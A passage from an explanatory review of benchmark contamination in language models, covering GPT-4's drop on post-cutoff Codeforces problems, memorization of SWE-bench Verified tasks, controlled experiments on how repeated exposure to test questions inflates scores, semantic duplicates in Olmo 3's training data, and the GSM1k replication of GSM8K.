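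Huang and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with DeepSeek-Coder, a smaller open model built for programming. On easy problems from January 2020 to September 2021, GPT-4 scored 73.2% and DeepSeek-Coder 22.7%. On later easy problems, GPT-4 scored 11.5% and DeepSeek-Coder 12.5%. The later comparison is a bit unfair to GPT-4, because DeepSeek-Coder was newer and may have trained on many of those problems. On problems from after March 2023, DeepSeek-Coder scored 9.0%. GPT-4 may therefore have kept a small lead on problems that were new to both models, but one far smaller than its 50-point lead on the older problems.

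### Does it matter how many copies were online?

If exposure explains the break, then GPT-4 should do better on old problems with many copies online than on those with few. In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) tested this on 6,738 Codeforces problems from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it. To estimate the number of copies, they counted how often each problem's name or ID appeared in relevant public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They measured success by the share of a problem's test cases that GPT-4's program passed.

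They then fitted a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the other fixed. In simplified form it is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,D + c\,\log G,$$

where $p$ is the probability of passing a test case, $D$ is the problem's difficulty and $G$ is its number of GitHub mentions. The values of $a$, $b$ and $c$ could differ before and after the cutoff.

The fraction $p/(1-p)$ is the odds of passing. A program that passes three tests for every one it fails has odds of 3. An odds ratio is the number by which the odds are multiplied when one factor goes up by one unit, so a ratio of 1 means the factor makes no difference. For GitHub mentions, measured on a logarithmic scale, the odds ratio was 1.045 before the cutoff and 1.000 after it. The 95% confidence intervals, 1.039 to 1.051 and 0.986 to 1.014, do not overlap.

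The earlier result is convincing because the link between copying and performance disappeared for problems published after the cutoff. People may prefer to copy problems that are clear or have neat solutions, and a model might do better on those even if it had never seen them. But if that explained the link, it should have appeared for new problems too.

The regression's intervals are probably too narrow, because it treats a problem's test cases (sometimes more than 500) as independent trials, while a wrong program tends to fail many of them together. The effect is also small. If the logarithm is the natural one, a hundred times as many GitHub mentions would raise a 50% chance of passing a test to only about 55%, which is far too little to explain the collapse that Huang and colleagues found. But GitHub mentions are a crude measure of exposure. Codeforces publishes contestants' solutions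 after every contest, so a problem that nobody mentions on GitHub can still have many solutions online.

Roberts and colleagues repeated the analysis on Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program and whose answers are normally a single number. The odds ratio for GitHub mentions was 1.478 on the 765 older puzzles, and GPT-4 solved none of the 72 newer ones. The zero is limited evidence against GPT-4, because the researchers asked for the answer alone and GPT-4 could not run code. Most people would have scored close to zero under the same conditions. GPT-4's correct answers to older puzzles are more suspicious, at least where the calculation is too long to do without a computer.

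### Why difficulty still mattered

In the same study, harder Codeforces problems had lower pass rates whether they were published before or after the cutoff, which counts against pure memorization. Each one-unit rise in difficulty on the study's scale multiplied the odds of passing a test by 0.084 for problems from before the cutoff and by 0.204 for those from after it.

GPT-4 passed more tests on the easy new problems than on the hard ones, as a human programmer would. If it could only recall stored solutions, it should have done equally badly on both, since it had none stored for any of these problems. So it must have used something more general than recall.

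The finding rules out recall of exact solutions as the full explanation for GPT-4's performance, but it doesn't show how much more general the model's ability is. Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval" would produce the same pattern, because a new easy problem is more likely than a new hard one to resemble an old problem. Roberts and colleagues also acknowledged that slight leakage of later problems into the training data, or an unmeasured factor, might contribute.

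### Were the new problems simply harder?

Comparing GPT-4's scores on problems published before and after its training cutoff is a reliable test only if the two sets of problems are otherwise alike. Contest problems may get harder over the years as contestants improve, in which case scores would fall even if GPT-4 had seen none of the problems in training.

Greater difficulty doesn't explain the drop on Codeforces well. The site rates each problem by how contestants performed on it, and GPT-4's score fell sharply within every difficulty band. Contestants may have improved over time, which would make old and new ratings slightly different in meaning, but the score fell within one week of September 2021, too short a time for contestants to improve that much.

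Newer problems may also be harder, which is a more serious worry where scores decline slowly. In *AlgoBench* (2026), GPT-4o, a 2024 successor to GPT-4, solved 82.4% of programming problems from 2020 but only 63.8% of those from 2024. On altered versions of the problems, it scored 38.2 points lower for 2020 and 23.1 points lower for 2024, which works out to 44.2% and 40.7%. If the problems had become much harder, the altered versions should have become harder too. But the score on those fell by only 3.5 points, compared with 18.6 for the originals, so familiarity with the older problems probably explains most of the decline.

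*Perish or Flourish?* (2026) tested GPT-4o in four programming languages on tasks from before and after its training cutoff. In Java, its pass rate fell from 52.0% on the earlier tasks to 32.8% on the later ones, and in Scala it fell from 35.8% to 21.6%. In OCaml and Haskell, for which there is much less code to train on, the pass rate stayed low and stable. If the later tasks were simply harder, the pass rate should have fallen in all four languages, although in OCaml and Haskell it had little room to fall.

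The other confounder is that solutions to a problem accumulate for years as people discuss and copy it, so a model's training data will contain fewer copies of a problem published a month before the cutoff than of one published five years before. Accuracy should therefore decline gradually, starting before the cutoff. *AntiLeakBench* (2024), which tests models on recently changed facts, found such early declines in some models and gave thin coverage of recent material as the probable reason. Codeforces is unusual because many solutions appear as soon as a contest ends, which may be why accuracy there drops so sharply at the cutoff. So the lack of a sharp drop on another benchmark is weak evidence that the benchmark wasn't in a model's training data.

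### New problems that GPT-4 could solve

The "Sparks" researchers also tested GPT-4 on new programming problems and got a much better result. They collected 100 problems that LeetCode, the interview-practice site, posted after 8 October 2022, more than a year after the cutoff. GPT-4 did about as well as LeetCode's human users.

A LeetCode problem may be older than its posting date, however. Codeforces contests require original problems, but LeetCode does not select for novelty, and many of its problems begin as questions that users remember from job interviews. A problem posted in late 2022 may have circulated on forums for years. *No Need to Lift a Finger Anymore?* (2023), a study of ChatGPT, reports a manual check for LeetCode problems from after 2021 that reformulated older ones, which found none. This is some evidence that the later problems were new, but the check compared them with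 older LeetCode problems and would miss interview questions that had appeared only on other sites.

*LiveCodeBench* (2024) is better evidence because it takes its dated problems from programming contests. The earliest are from May 2023, at least a year and a half after GPT-4's training cutoff. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 78.4% of the easy problems, 21.2% of the medium ones and 2.3% of the hard ones, so it could write correct programs for problems it had not seen.

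The 78.4% is compatible with the 11.7% on new easy Codeforces problems because "easy" means different things on different sites. LiveCodeBench includes problems from LeetCode contests, which a standard technique will often solve, whereas even an easy Codeforces problem tends to need a small insight. Most likely, GPT-4 could apply familiar techniques to new problems but was poor at finding an unfamiliar step, a weakness that its high scores on old Codeforces problems had hidden.

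Most models in LiveCodeBench, except DeepSeek's, showed no significant change from month to month. *DeepSeek-Coder* (2024) had reported that its models and GPT-4 Turbo did better on LeetCode contests from July and August than on others, and warned of possible contamination.

### Is there still a break in newer models?

School and university mathematics contests supply new problems every year. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, tested models on such contests within hours or days after they took place. To measure contamination in older contests, they compared scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American contest for strong high-school students. They allowed for changes in difficulty by converting each score to a percentile of human contestants. Without contamination, a model's percentile should be about the same in both years.

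Many models beat that prediction on AIME 2024, often by 10 to 20 percentage points, and one (QwQ-Preview-32B) beat it by about 40. The gap was much smaller on HMMT, a less famous contest run by Harvard and MIT students. So scores still dropped on the 2025 problems, but for most models the drop was moderate. Some of AIME 2025 was not new, since the researchers found 8 of its 30 problems online in similar form. These were mostly easy and did not change the overall results.

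On written proofs, scores dropped less after the cutoff, and less consistently. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compared scores on contests from before and after each model's training cutoff. On what appears to be the usual seven-point scale, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.01 points higher on the older problems, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.44 higher, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.40 higher. All three did better on older problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but on some other contests the effect was mixed or reversed.

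By 2026, it had become hard to find a drop in the leading models' scores on newer problems. MathArena now builds questions from mathematics papers published in the previous month. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) report that a model's scores on editions from before and after its release are "almost always very consistent". *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) likewise found no consistent drop on recent exams.

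*InteractBench* (2026) found no sudden drop in competitive programming scores at the training cutoff for six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. But its method could easily hide one, because each point on its curves is the average score on all problems from a given year onwards, which would make a sudden drop look like a gentle slope. High scores can also hide a drop, since a model that solves every problem from both before and after its cutoff can't show a difference. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 100% on AIME 2026, according to MathArena results reproduced in *TCSAlgBench* (2026).

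Results on hard problems that were certainly new to the model are more convincing. The organizers of the Putnam, a very difficult contest for American undergraduates, gave Dekoninck and colleagues the December 2025 problems at the time of the competition, and the official jury marked the models' answers. DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale, run in a harness designed for proofs, scored 86%, which would have placed it among the top three human contestants.

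Project Euler allows a fairly direct comparison between GPT-4 and newer models. In 2025, GPT-5 got 55% on 20 recent puzzles. Dekoninck and colleagues have since tested models on the latest puzzle every week, and they report that models now solve these puzzles regularly. No official solutions are public, so they check the answers by submitting them to the website. Some of the improvement comes from tools, because the newer models could write and run programs, which GPT-4 could not do in the 2023 study. But the models still had to work out what program to write. GPT-4 did fail on new problems, but later language models can solve problems of this kind.

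### SWE-bench Verified

Memorization still occurs, and the best-documented recent case is in software engineering. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each based on a resolved issue from one of 12 public Python projects. The model receives a description of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change that passes tests it can't see. The original fixes are public, and most are older than the models that developers now test, so researchers can't usefully compare results on tasks from before and after a model's training cutoff.

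OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a different approach, in which GPT-5 questioned three other models about each task over 15 turns, trying to draw out details that the prompts had not given away. All three had memorized some of the tasks. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one from a short snippet of its description, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the relevant file word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task's description and fix from only the task's ID.

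This kind of memory can help a model pass tests it would fail on skill alone. Some of the hidden tests require details that the task description never mentions. In one such task, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, and GPT-5.2's chain of thought shows that the model remembered roughly which version of the software introduced the parameter. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

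Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure how much of the score depends on familiarity by revealing each task description piece by piece and asking the model for details they hadn't yet revealed. Every model they tested showed signs of recall on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled parts of the fix or the tests on more than 18%. The 65% figure probably overstates how much of the benchmark itself the models memorized. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench tasks and up to 53% of the time for code from outside the benchmark.

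Chen and colleagues then disguised the projects by rewording the task descriptions, renaming files and functions consistently (`QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reordering the code and rewriting parts of it without changing what it did.

| Model | Original tasks solved | Disguised tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
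| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall) | 56.7% | 42.3% |

Renaming lowered scores the most. To check whether the disguise itself made tasks harder, the researchers applied it to 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. With so few tasks solved, the test could have missed a modest effect, but the result supports the researchers' view that the models had been relying on familiar names.

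The models kept between three-quarters and nine-tenths of their scores when the tasks were disguised. GPT-4's score on new easy Codeforces problems was about a seventh of its score on old ones. The two tests differ too much for an exact comparison, and a model may still recognize a disguised task. Even so, these newer models seem to depend much less than GPT-4 did on having seen the particular problem.

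According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screens SWE-bench tasks for signs of memorization and excludes suspicious ones from its main scores. OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken for other reasons, such as tests that reject correct solutions. SWE Atlas uses new tasks, and the successful solutions by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 bore little resemblance to its reference solutions, so the models had at least not copied them out.

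## How much does exposure to test questions raise a score?

In controlled experiments, the gain from exposure has ranged from nothing to nearly 100 percentage points. The gain depends mainly on how often the model trained on a question, how much other text it trained on afterwards, and how large the model was.

Researchers can't measure the effect of exposure from GPT-4's published results, because the questions that leaked into its training data may have been easier or harder than the rest, as the odd LSAT result suggests. Instead, they train one version of an open model on data that includes test questions and another on data that doesn't, then compare the scores.

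### How many copies does it take?

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch in five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters. They mixed up to 3,162 copies of the 5,000 test problems and worked solutions from MATH, a set of competition math problems, into the web text used for training. They trained a separate model for each combination of size and number of copies.

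Including up to ten copies of the test problems in the training data hardly changed scores, which were close to zero. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum. The researchers then reworded the problems while keeping the numbers, and separately changed the numbers while keeping the wording. Even the models trained on 316 copies solved almost none of the problems in either version, so the whole gain came from memorization.

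A hundred copies of the test set is a lot for models this small. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up about 2% of the largest model's training data, which seems unlikely to happen by accident. The models were also too weak to solve such problems without having seen them, so they could score only by memorizing the answers.

Training on even one copy of the test had a measurable effect, though not on the scores. The researchers estimated how well a model could predict the test solutions, token by token, if it trained on clean text with unlimited computing power. Almost every model trained on a single copy beat that limit. The estimate extrapolates far beyond the small models it is based on, but it shows that a model can become much better at predicting a solution without being able to write it out.

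### Why memorized solutions break down

A multiple-choice answer is one letter, but solutions in the MATH benchmark run from 15 to almost 2,000 tokens. A model that relies on memory has to recall nearly every token correctly. If each token had a 99% chance of being right, the model would reproduce a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time.

In practice, later tokens tend to be easier, because more of the solution is already there to continue. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the loss on the $t$-th token roughly follows $E + A\,t^{-\alpha}$, where $E$, $A$ and $\alpha$ depend on the model and the number of copies. The probability of reproducing a solution of $T$ tokens is then about

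$$P(T) \approx \exp\!\left(-E\,(T-1) - \frac{A}{1-\alpha}\left(T^{1-\alpha}-1\right)\right).$$

If $E$ is clearly above zero, this probability shrinks exponentially with length. After many copies, $E$ is close to zero and $\alpha$ is above 1. The risk per token then falls so fast that the probability levels off above zero, so the model can recite solutions of any length.

Sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, matters for the same reason. At temperature 0 the model always writes the most probable token. At temperature 1 it picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so a single unlikely token can stop it from reproducing a memorized solution. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models with ten copies or fewer, but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. In the largest model with 316 copies, accuracy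 fell by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of about 400 tokens.

We should therefore expect exposure to inflate scores more easily on a multiple-choice benchmark such as MMLU than on one that requires written solutions. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of exposure on a mix of seven multiple-choice benchmarks. The largest model tested, with 1.6 billion parameters, scored 52.1% on questions that were not in its training data, 67.6% on those that appeared there four times and 95.4% on those that appeared 144 times.

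### What later training does

Training on more fresh text weakens the effect of exposure to test questions. In one of Bordt and colleagues' small models, 12 copies of a question raised accuracy by 18 points. When they trained a model of the same size on 7.5 times as much text, the gain was too small to detect. They also inserted four copies of four benchmarks partway through the training of OLMo-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. Scores immediately rose by an average of 17 points, but 87% of that gain had disappeared after 13% of the remaining training.

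*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found similar forgetting, although a gain from 144 copies was still detectable. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) found that, in models of up to 8 billion parameters, memorization depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the training set. A benchmark copied onto ten websites is therefore a smaller problem in a larger training set.

Forgetting reduces the effect of exposure on scores least when test questions have been widely copied. Bordt and colleagues found that models remembered a question best when its copies were spread evenly through training. Copies of a popular benchmark's questions are probably spread this way, since they appear across the web.

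The advantage from seeing test questions can also return after it seems to have disappeared. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) put five copies of two test sets, GSM8K and the Python exercises of MBPP, near the start of a 25-billion-token training run. By the end, the contaminated models scored about the same as clean ones. The researchers then trained both groups of models on the benchmarks' practice problems, which contained no test questions, and the contaminated models moved ahead again, usually by 2 to 4 points.

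With supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked answers, this lead appeared only on the leaked benchmarks. With reinforcement learning, a smaller lead also appeared on related benchmarks that had not leaked, so the models had apparently learned something general from the leaked questions. Schaeffer and colleagues measured prediction loss and found a different result for supervised fine-tuning. Training on practice problems made lightly contaminated models better at predicting the MATH test solutions but made heavily contaminated models worse, because it overwrote what they had stored. The same training usually improved their predictions on new problems, so a model's test score can fall even while it is learning.

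A model has less time to forget test questions it sees late in training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six benchmarks. It averaged 53.3%, compared with 42.5% for a model fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples. A model fine-tuned on 1.2 million clean examples scored higher than both, at 61.2%, but needed far more data.

### Questions that nobody could work out

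On an ordinary benchmark, a correct answer to a leaked question may come from memory or from skill. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) ruled out skill as an explanation. Each of the 2,048 tasks gives a database query or a short Python program with one value missing, such as a cut-off, and four candidates for that value. The right one is set by an invented registry that the model can't see, so without exposure the model can only guess and should be right 25% of the time.

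Singh split the tasks into two halves and trained a separate adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to an existing model, on the answers to each half. Each task therefore has one score from an adapter that had seen its answer and one from an adapter that hadn't, so neither the task's difficulty nor the amount of training can explain the difference between the two scores.

| Model and task type | Not exposed | Exposed | Gain (points) | Gain when reworded | Gain with structure kept but fields renamed |
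|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, database queries | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, database queries | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

All the gains are too large to be chance, at least for these particular adapters. They also persist when the tasks are reworded, whereas the gains on MATH did not. This is probably because each LeakScale task, unlike a MATH problem, has a unique key that stays the same in every version, so the model only has to connect that key with a value.

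The gains are modest given that each adapter trained on every answer in its half 64 times. They also depend on settings such as temperature, which was 1.8 for one row of the table and 0.7 for the others. LeakScale is good evidence that exposure raises scores, but its average gain of 6.3 points is too specific to this setup to subtract from a model's MMLU score. Singh similarly notes that the experiment measures the effect of deliberate exposure after pre-training, not the average effect of leaks from the web.

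### Matching GPT-4 with reworded questions

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, studied how much exposure to reworded test questions could raise a weak model's score. They had a stronger language model do the rewording. In one GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks "lay" 16 eggs a day, and she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. In the reworded version, the ducks "produce" the eggs and Janet "consumes" three, but the numbers are the same.

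| Benchmark | Model with 13 billion parameters | Original score | After training on reworded questions | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2 | 54.8% | 85.9% | 86.4% |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 | 28.7% | 95.3% | 92.0% |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama | 36.0% | 81.1% | 67.0% |

A search for matching strings, the kind of check OpenAI had used, found no contamination. The MMLU score still reached 80.9% when the training questions and their options were in Chinese. HumanEval solutions translated into the programming language C helped much less, raising the score only to 48.2%.

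The experiment proves that a model much weaker than GPT-4 can match GPT-4's scores after training on reworded test questions that a string search doesn't detect. That doesn't make it likely that GPT-4 got its scores this way. Yang and colleagues trained their models on the reworded MMLU questions 16 times, at the end of training, while accidental contamination would be mixed in with far more other data.

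Real training data contains reworded test questions. Yang and colleagues used embeddings to find the training texts closest to each test question, then had GPT-4 judge whether they were rewordings. In parts of two large public datasets, they found overlaps with 8% to 18% of HumanEval. They also report in a blog post about this work, *Catch me if you can!* (2023), that some MATH test problems closely match problems in the benchmark's practice set. GPT-4 trained on some of that practice set, so it may have seen close matches to test problems.

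### Searching for duplicates in a real training set

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, ran the most thorough search so far, looking for semantic duplicates of test questions in the published training data of the model Olmo 3. They call training on these duplicates "soft contamination".

They computed embeddings for all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a random 1% of its pre-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text. For each test question, they ranked the training texts by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. Similar texts aren't necessarily duplicates, so they used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to check up to 100 close matches per question from each of five datasets. They then rechecked the accepted pairs with a stronger model,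 Gemini 3 Pro.

They found at least one semantic duplicate for 76% of the Codeforces problems and for all of the MBPP exercises. They also came across exact copies of at least half of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. (The developers have since fixed this.)

One of the MBPP pairs makes clear how different two "duplicates" can look. The test exercise gives a string of zeros and ones and asks for the stretch in which the zeros outnumber the ones by the most. In 10010001, the best stretch is 001000, with five zeros and one 1, so the answer is 4. The training text asks for the largest sum of neighbouring numbers in a list. If every zero counts as +1 and every one as −1, the first problem becomes the second. The same short program solves both by keeping a running total, resetting it when it drops below zero, and remembering the highest value.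 (The training text also contains a mistake, giving the sum of 2, 4, −3 and 5 as 11.)

Spiesberger and colleagues applied OpenAI's 50-character check to all the duplicate pairs they had confirmed, and it caught 6.5% of the Codeforces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. Combined, all the methods they tried caught 10.9% and 0.6%. These figures are shares of pairs, but OpenAI flagged a question after a single match, so its check would catch a somewhat larger share of the questions that have many duplicates.

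The researchers compared the judge with their own labels on 190 pairs and found that it missed many duplicates in which the training problem was more general than the test problem. They therefore call their figures lower bounds. That is reasonable for Codeforces but less certain for MBPP, where the judge wrongly accepted about 5% of unrelated pairs. At that rate, checking 100 matches per question would give almost every question a false duplicate, though the second check should have removed many of them. Stronger evidence of duplication in MBPP is that 90% of its exercises already had a duplicate among their very closest matches. These are beginners' exercises, such as finding the volume of a sphere, so a large training set very likely contains them.

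The Codeforces figure is more surprising, but it depends on a broad definition of a match. Only about a quarter of the Codeforces pairs were near-verbatim copies or paraphrases in the same language, while 63% were different problems that the same algorithm solves.

### Practising on half a benchmark

To measure how such duplicates affect scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each benchmark in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, with chains of thought written by Claude Opus 4.5, then tested it on the original questions from both halves and on a related benchmark. They call it shallow generalization when scores rise on the unseen half but not on the related benchmark.

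MuSR, one of the benchmarks, contains long murder mysteries generated from a logical outline of clues. Its semantic duplicates in the table are new stories based on the same outline. The MBPP duplicates are reworded exercises with different programs as solutions.

| Fine-tuning data | Seen half | Unseen half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR: none | — | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR: exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
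| MuSR: semantic duplicates | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| MBPP: none | — | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP: exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP: semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points on both the seen and unseen halves, so it hadn't simply memorized the answers to the murder mysteries. On MBPP, exact copies mostly helped with the seen exercises, while semantic duplicates helped almost equally with both halves. On ZebraLogic, exact copies raised scores by 11.5 points on the seen half and 6.5 on the unseen half, but semantic duplicates barely helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered scores. Fine-tuning on texts that had similar embeddings but were not duplicates did not help on any of the three benchmarks.

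These doses were unrealistically high, so the researchers also tried a rate based on Olmo 3's data. They estimated that any given MBPP exercise has about 4 duplicates per 10,000 training examples. They fine-tuned three models on 9,500 ordinary examples and 500 MuSR duplicates, four for each mystery in the seen half. After ten passes through the data, the contaminated models beat the clean ones on unseen mysteries by 11.4 points (Olmo 3), 9.9 points (Qwen3) and 11.4 points (Qwen3.5).

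This experiment is less realistic than its description suggests. The rate comes from beginners' programming exercises, but the researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched. They also duplicated 125 mysteries at once, so murder mysteries made up 5% of the fine-tuning examples. Olmo 3 showed no gain on unseen mysteries after five passes, and part of the later gap arose because the clean model got worse. The Qwen results are more convincing because both clean models had improved from their starting points.

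### Isn't this how students learn?

The gain on the unseen half resembles what students get from practising on past papers, since the fine-tuning data contained only other questions of the same kind. Some of the gain may come from the quality of the chains of thought used for training. On the exact copies of MuSR, Olmo 3 reached 87.1% when Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the chains of thought and 82.5% when a weaker model wrote them.

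If practice on murder mysteries improves only murder mysteries, a high MuSR score is poor evidence of general reasoning. The experiment provides weak evidence about how far the learning extends. The gains on MuSR and ZebraLogic appeared narrow, but the related benchmarks used to check this could hardly have revealed a wider benefit. Olmo 3 was close to guessing on the detective stories paired with MuSR, and the benchmark paired with ZebraLogic consists of science questions. The best match was between MBPP and HumanEval, which both ask for short Python programs. Here the benefit was broader, as semantic duplicates raised the HumanEval score by almost 12 points.

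The zeros-and-ones pair is also hard for a strict sceptic to explain. A model that has learned to find the largest sum still has to identify that the new problem can be converted into the old one. If it does so reliably, it has applied a learned method to an unfamiliar question, which is a modest kind of generalization. Spiesberger and colleagues warn against using their results to debunk language models, and say that benchmark gains are partly shallow, "not that they are illusory".

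### From small models to GPT-4

GPT-4 is larger than the models in these experiments, and each copy of a test question in the training data seems to raise a larger model's score more. When Bordt and colleagues trained models on the same amount of text, four copies raised accuracy by 5 points in a model with 124 million parameters and by 20 points in one with 1.6 billion. But large models are usually trained on more text too, which weakens the effect of the copies. Bordt and colleagues estimated from the training settings of Llama 3 405B, a much larger open model, that it had probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data. They could not test this directly, and even if they are right, the other 90% could have included benchmark questions.

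A strong model also has less room to improve. A model that would answer 80% of a benchmark's questions correctly without exposure can gain at most 20 points from it, while the tiny models that started near zero on MATH could gain nearly 100.

Exposure also varies greatly between current models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four open models by letting them keep writing after they had answered a test question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited other test questions with their answers, covering 96% of HumanEval and 80% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base recited 9% of HumanEval and less than 1% of GSM8K. Marking every recited question as wrong lowered ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6, and DeepSeek's from 78.0 to 76.5.

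That correction is too large, because a model may be able to solve a question that it can also recite. On GSM8K, the correction cut ERNIE's score from 91.2% to 17.2%. The same figures imply that ERNIE answered about 92% of the recited questions correctly and about 86% of the others. If the others were truly unseen and equally hard, exposure raised its overall score by about 5 points, far less than the 74 points that the correction removed. That estimate could be too low, since ERNIE may have memorized questions that it didn't recite.

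The closest thing to a controlled experiment on GPT-4 is still the drop in its Codeforces scores on problems published after its training cutoff. That drop is far larger than the 10- or 11-point effect of MuSR duplicates, but it can't be used to estimate how much exposure raised GPT-4's exam scores, because unseen contest problems are much harder than unseen routine questions.

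## Do the scores hold on new questions of the same kind?

GPT-4 did as well on new school mathematics problems modeled on the GSM8K benchmark as on GSM8K itself, while some smaller models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. GPT-4's MMLU score is harder to check, because the best replacement for MMLU differs from it in several ways besides being new.

A fair test of GPT-4's exam-style scores needs new questions as routine as the old ones. Researchers write these to match a benchmark in style and difficulty, and keep them private so that models can't train on them. They then compare the two scores:

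$$S_{\text{old}} - S_{\text{new}} = \text{inflation} + \text{extra difficulty of the new questions} + \text{chance}.$$

The difference between the scores on old and new questions is a good estimate of inflation only if the new questions are about as hard as the old ones and there are enough of them to keep the effect of chance small.

### A second GSM8K

The most careful match to GSM8K is GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems that Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned for the data company Scale AI and described in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one with a set number of steps, without help from a language model. In one problem, Lee buys six shares at $40 each and wants to make $24 in total, so he has to sell them at $44 each. A second person solved each problem without seeing the intended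 answer, and the company discarded any problem where the two answers differed. It then removed more problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

People could barely tell the two sets apart. Given four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, they picked the odd one out 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In a timed test, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 from GSM1k. With so few people, the test could miss GSM1k being slightly easier or harder. Zhang and colleagues also tried models older than GSM8K, but one of them, GPT-2, solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either set, too few to reveal much of a difference.

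| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 75.0% |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% |

Microsoft's Phi models and the smaller Mistral models scored lower on the new problems at almost every size. The Yi, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern less strongly. But even Phi-2 solved half of the new problems, so it can't have relied on memorized answers alone.

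GPT-4's gain of 1.2 points could be due to chance. Given the sizes of the two sets, a 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 3. So if the sets are equally hard, exposure to the GSM8K test questions added very little to GPT-4's score. The result held when Zhang and colleagues used a different prompt, with which GPT-4 scored 91.9% and 92.7% on the two sets. The losses of some open models varied more between prompts. Llama 3 8B Instruct, for example, lost 6.2 points with the standard prompt but 2.3 with the other.

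The leading models may have lost nothing because they could solve the problems anyway, or because their developers had filtered the training data more carefully. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, because Mistral Large held its score while the smaller Mistral models generally slipped, and it would be odd for a company to clean the data for only one of its models.

GSM1k can't distinguish general ability from skill at GSM8K-style problems. GPT-4 had trained on some of GSM8K's practice problems, and GSM1k's writers made their problems as similar to those as they could. A model that had learned only to solve problems of this kind would therefore score equally on GSM8K and GSM1k. The result does rule out memorized test answers as the main source of GPT-4's 92%.

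### Does a larger loss mean more memorization?

If the scores fell because models had memorized test questions, the models whose scores fell most should also assign the highest probability to the text of GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues measured this as the log probability of each test example divided by its length in characters, which makes models that divide text into tokens differently comparable.

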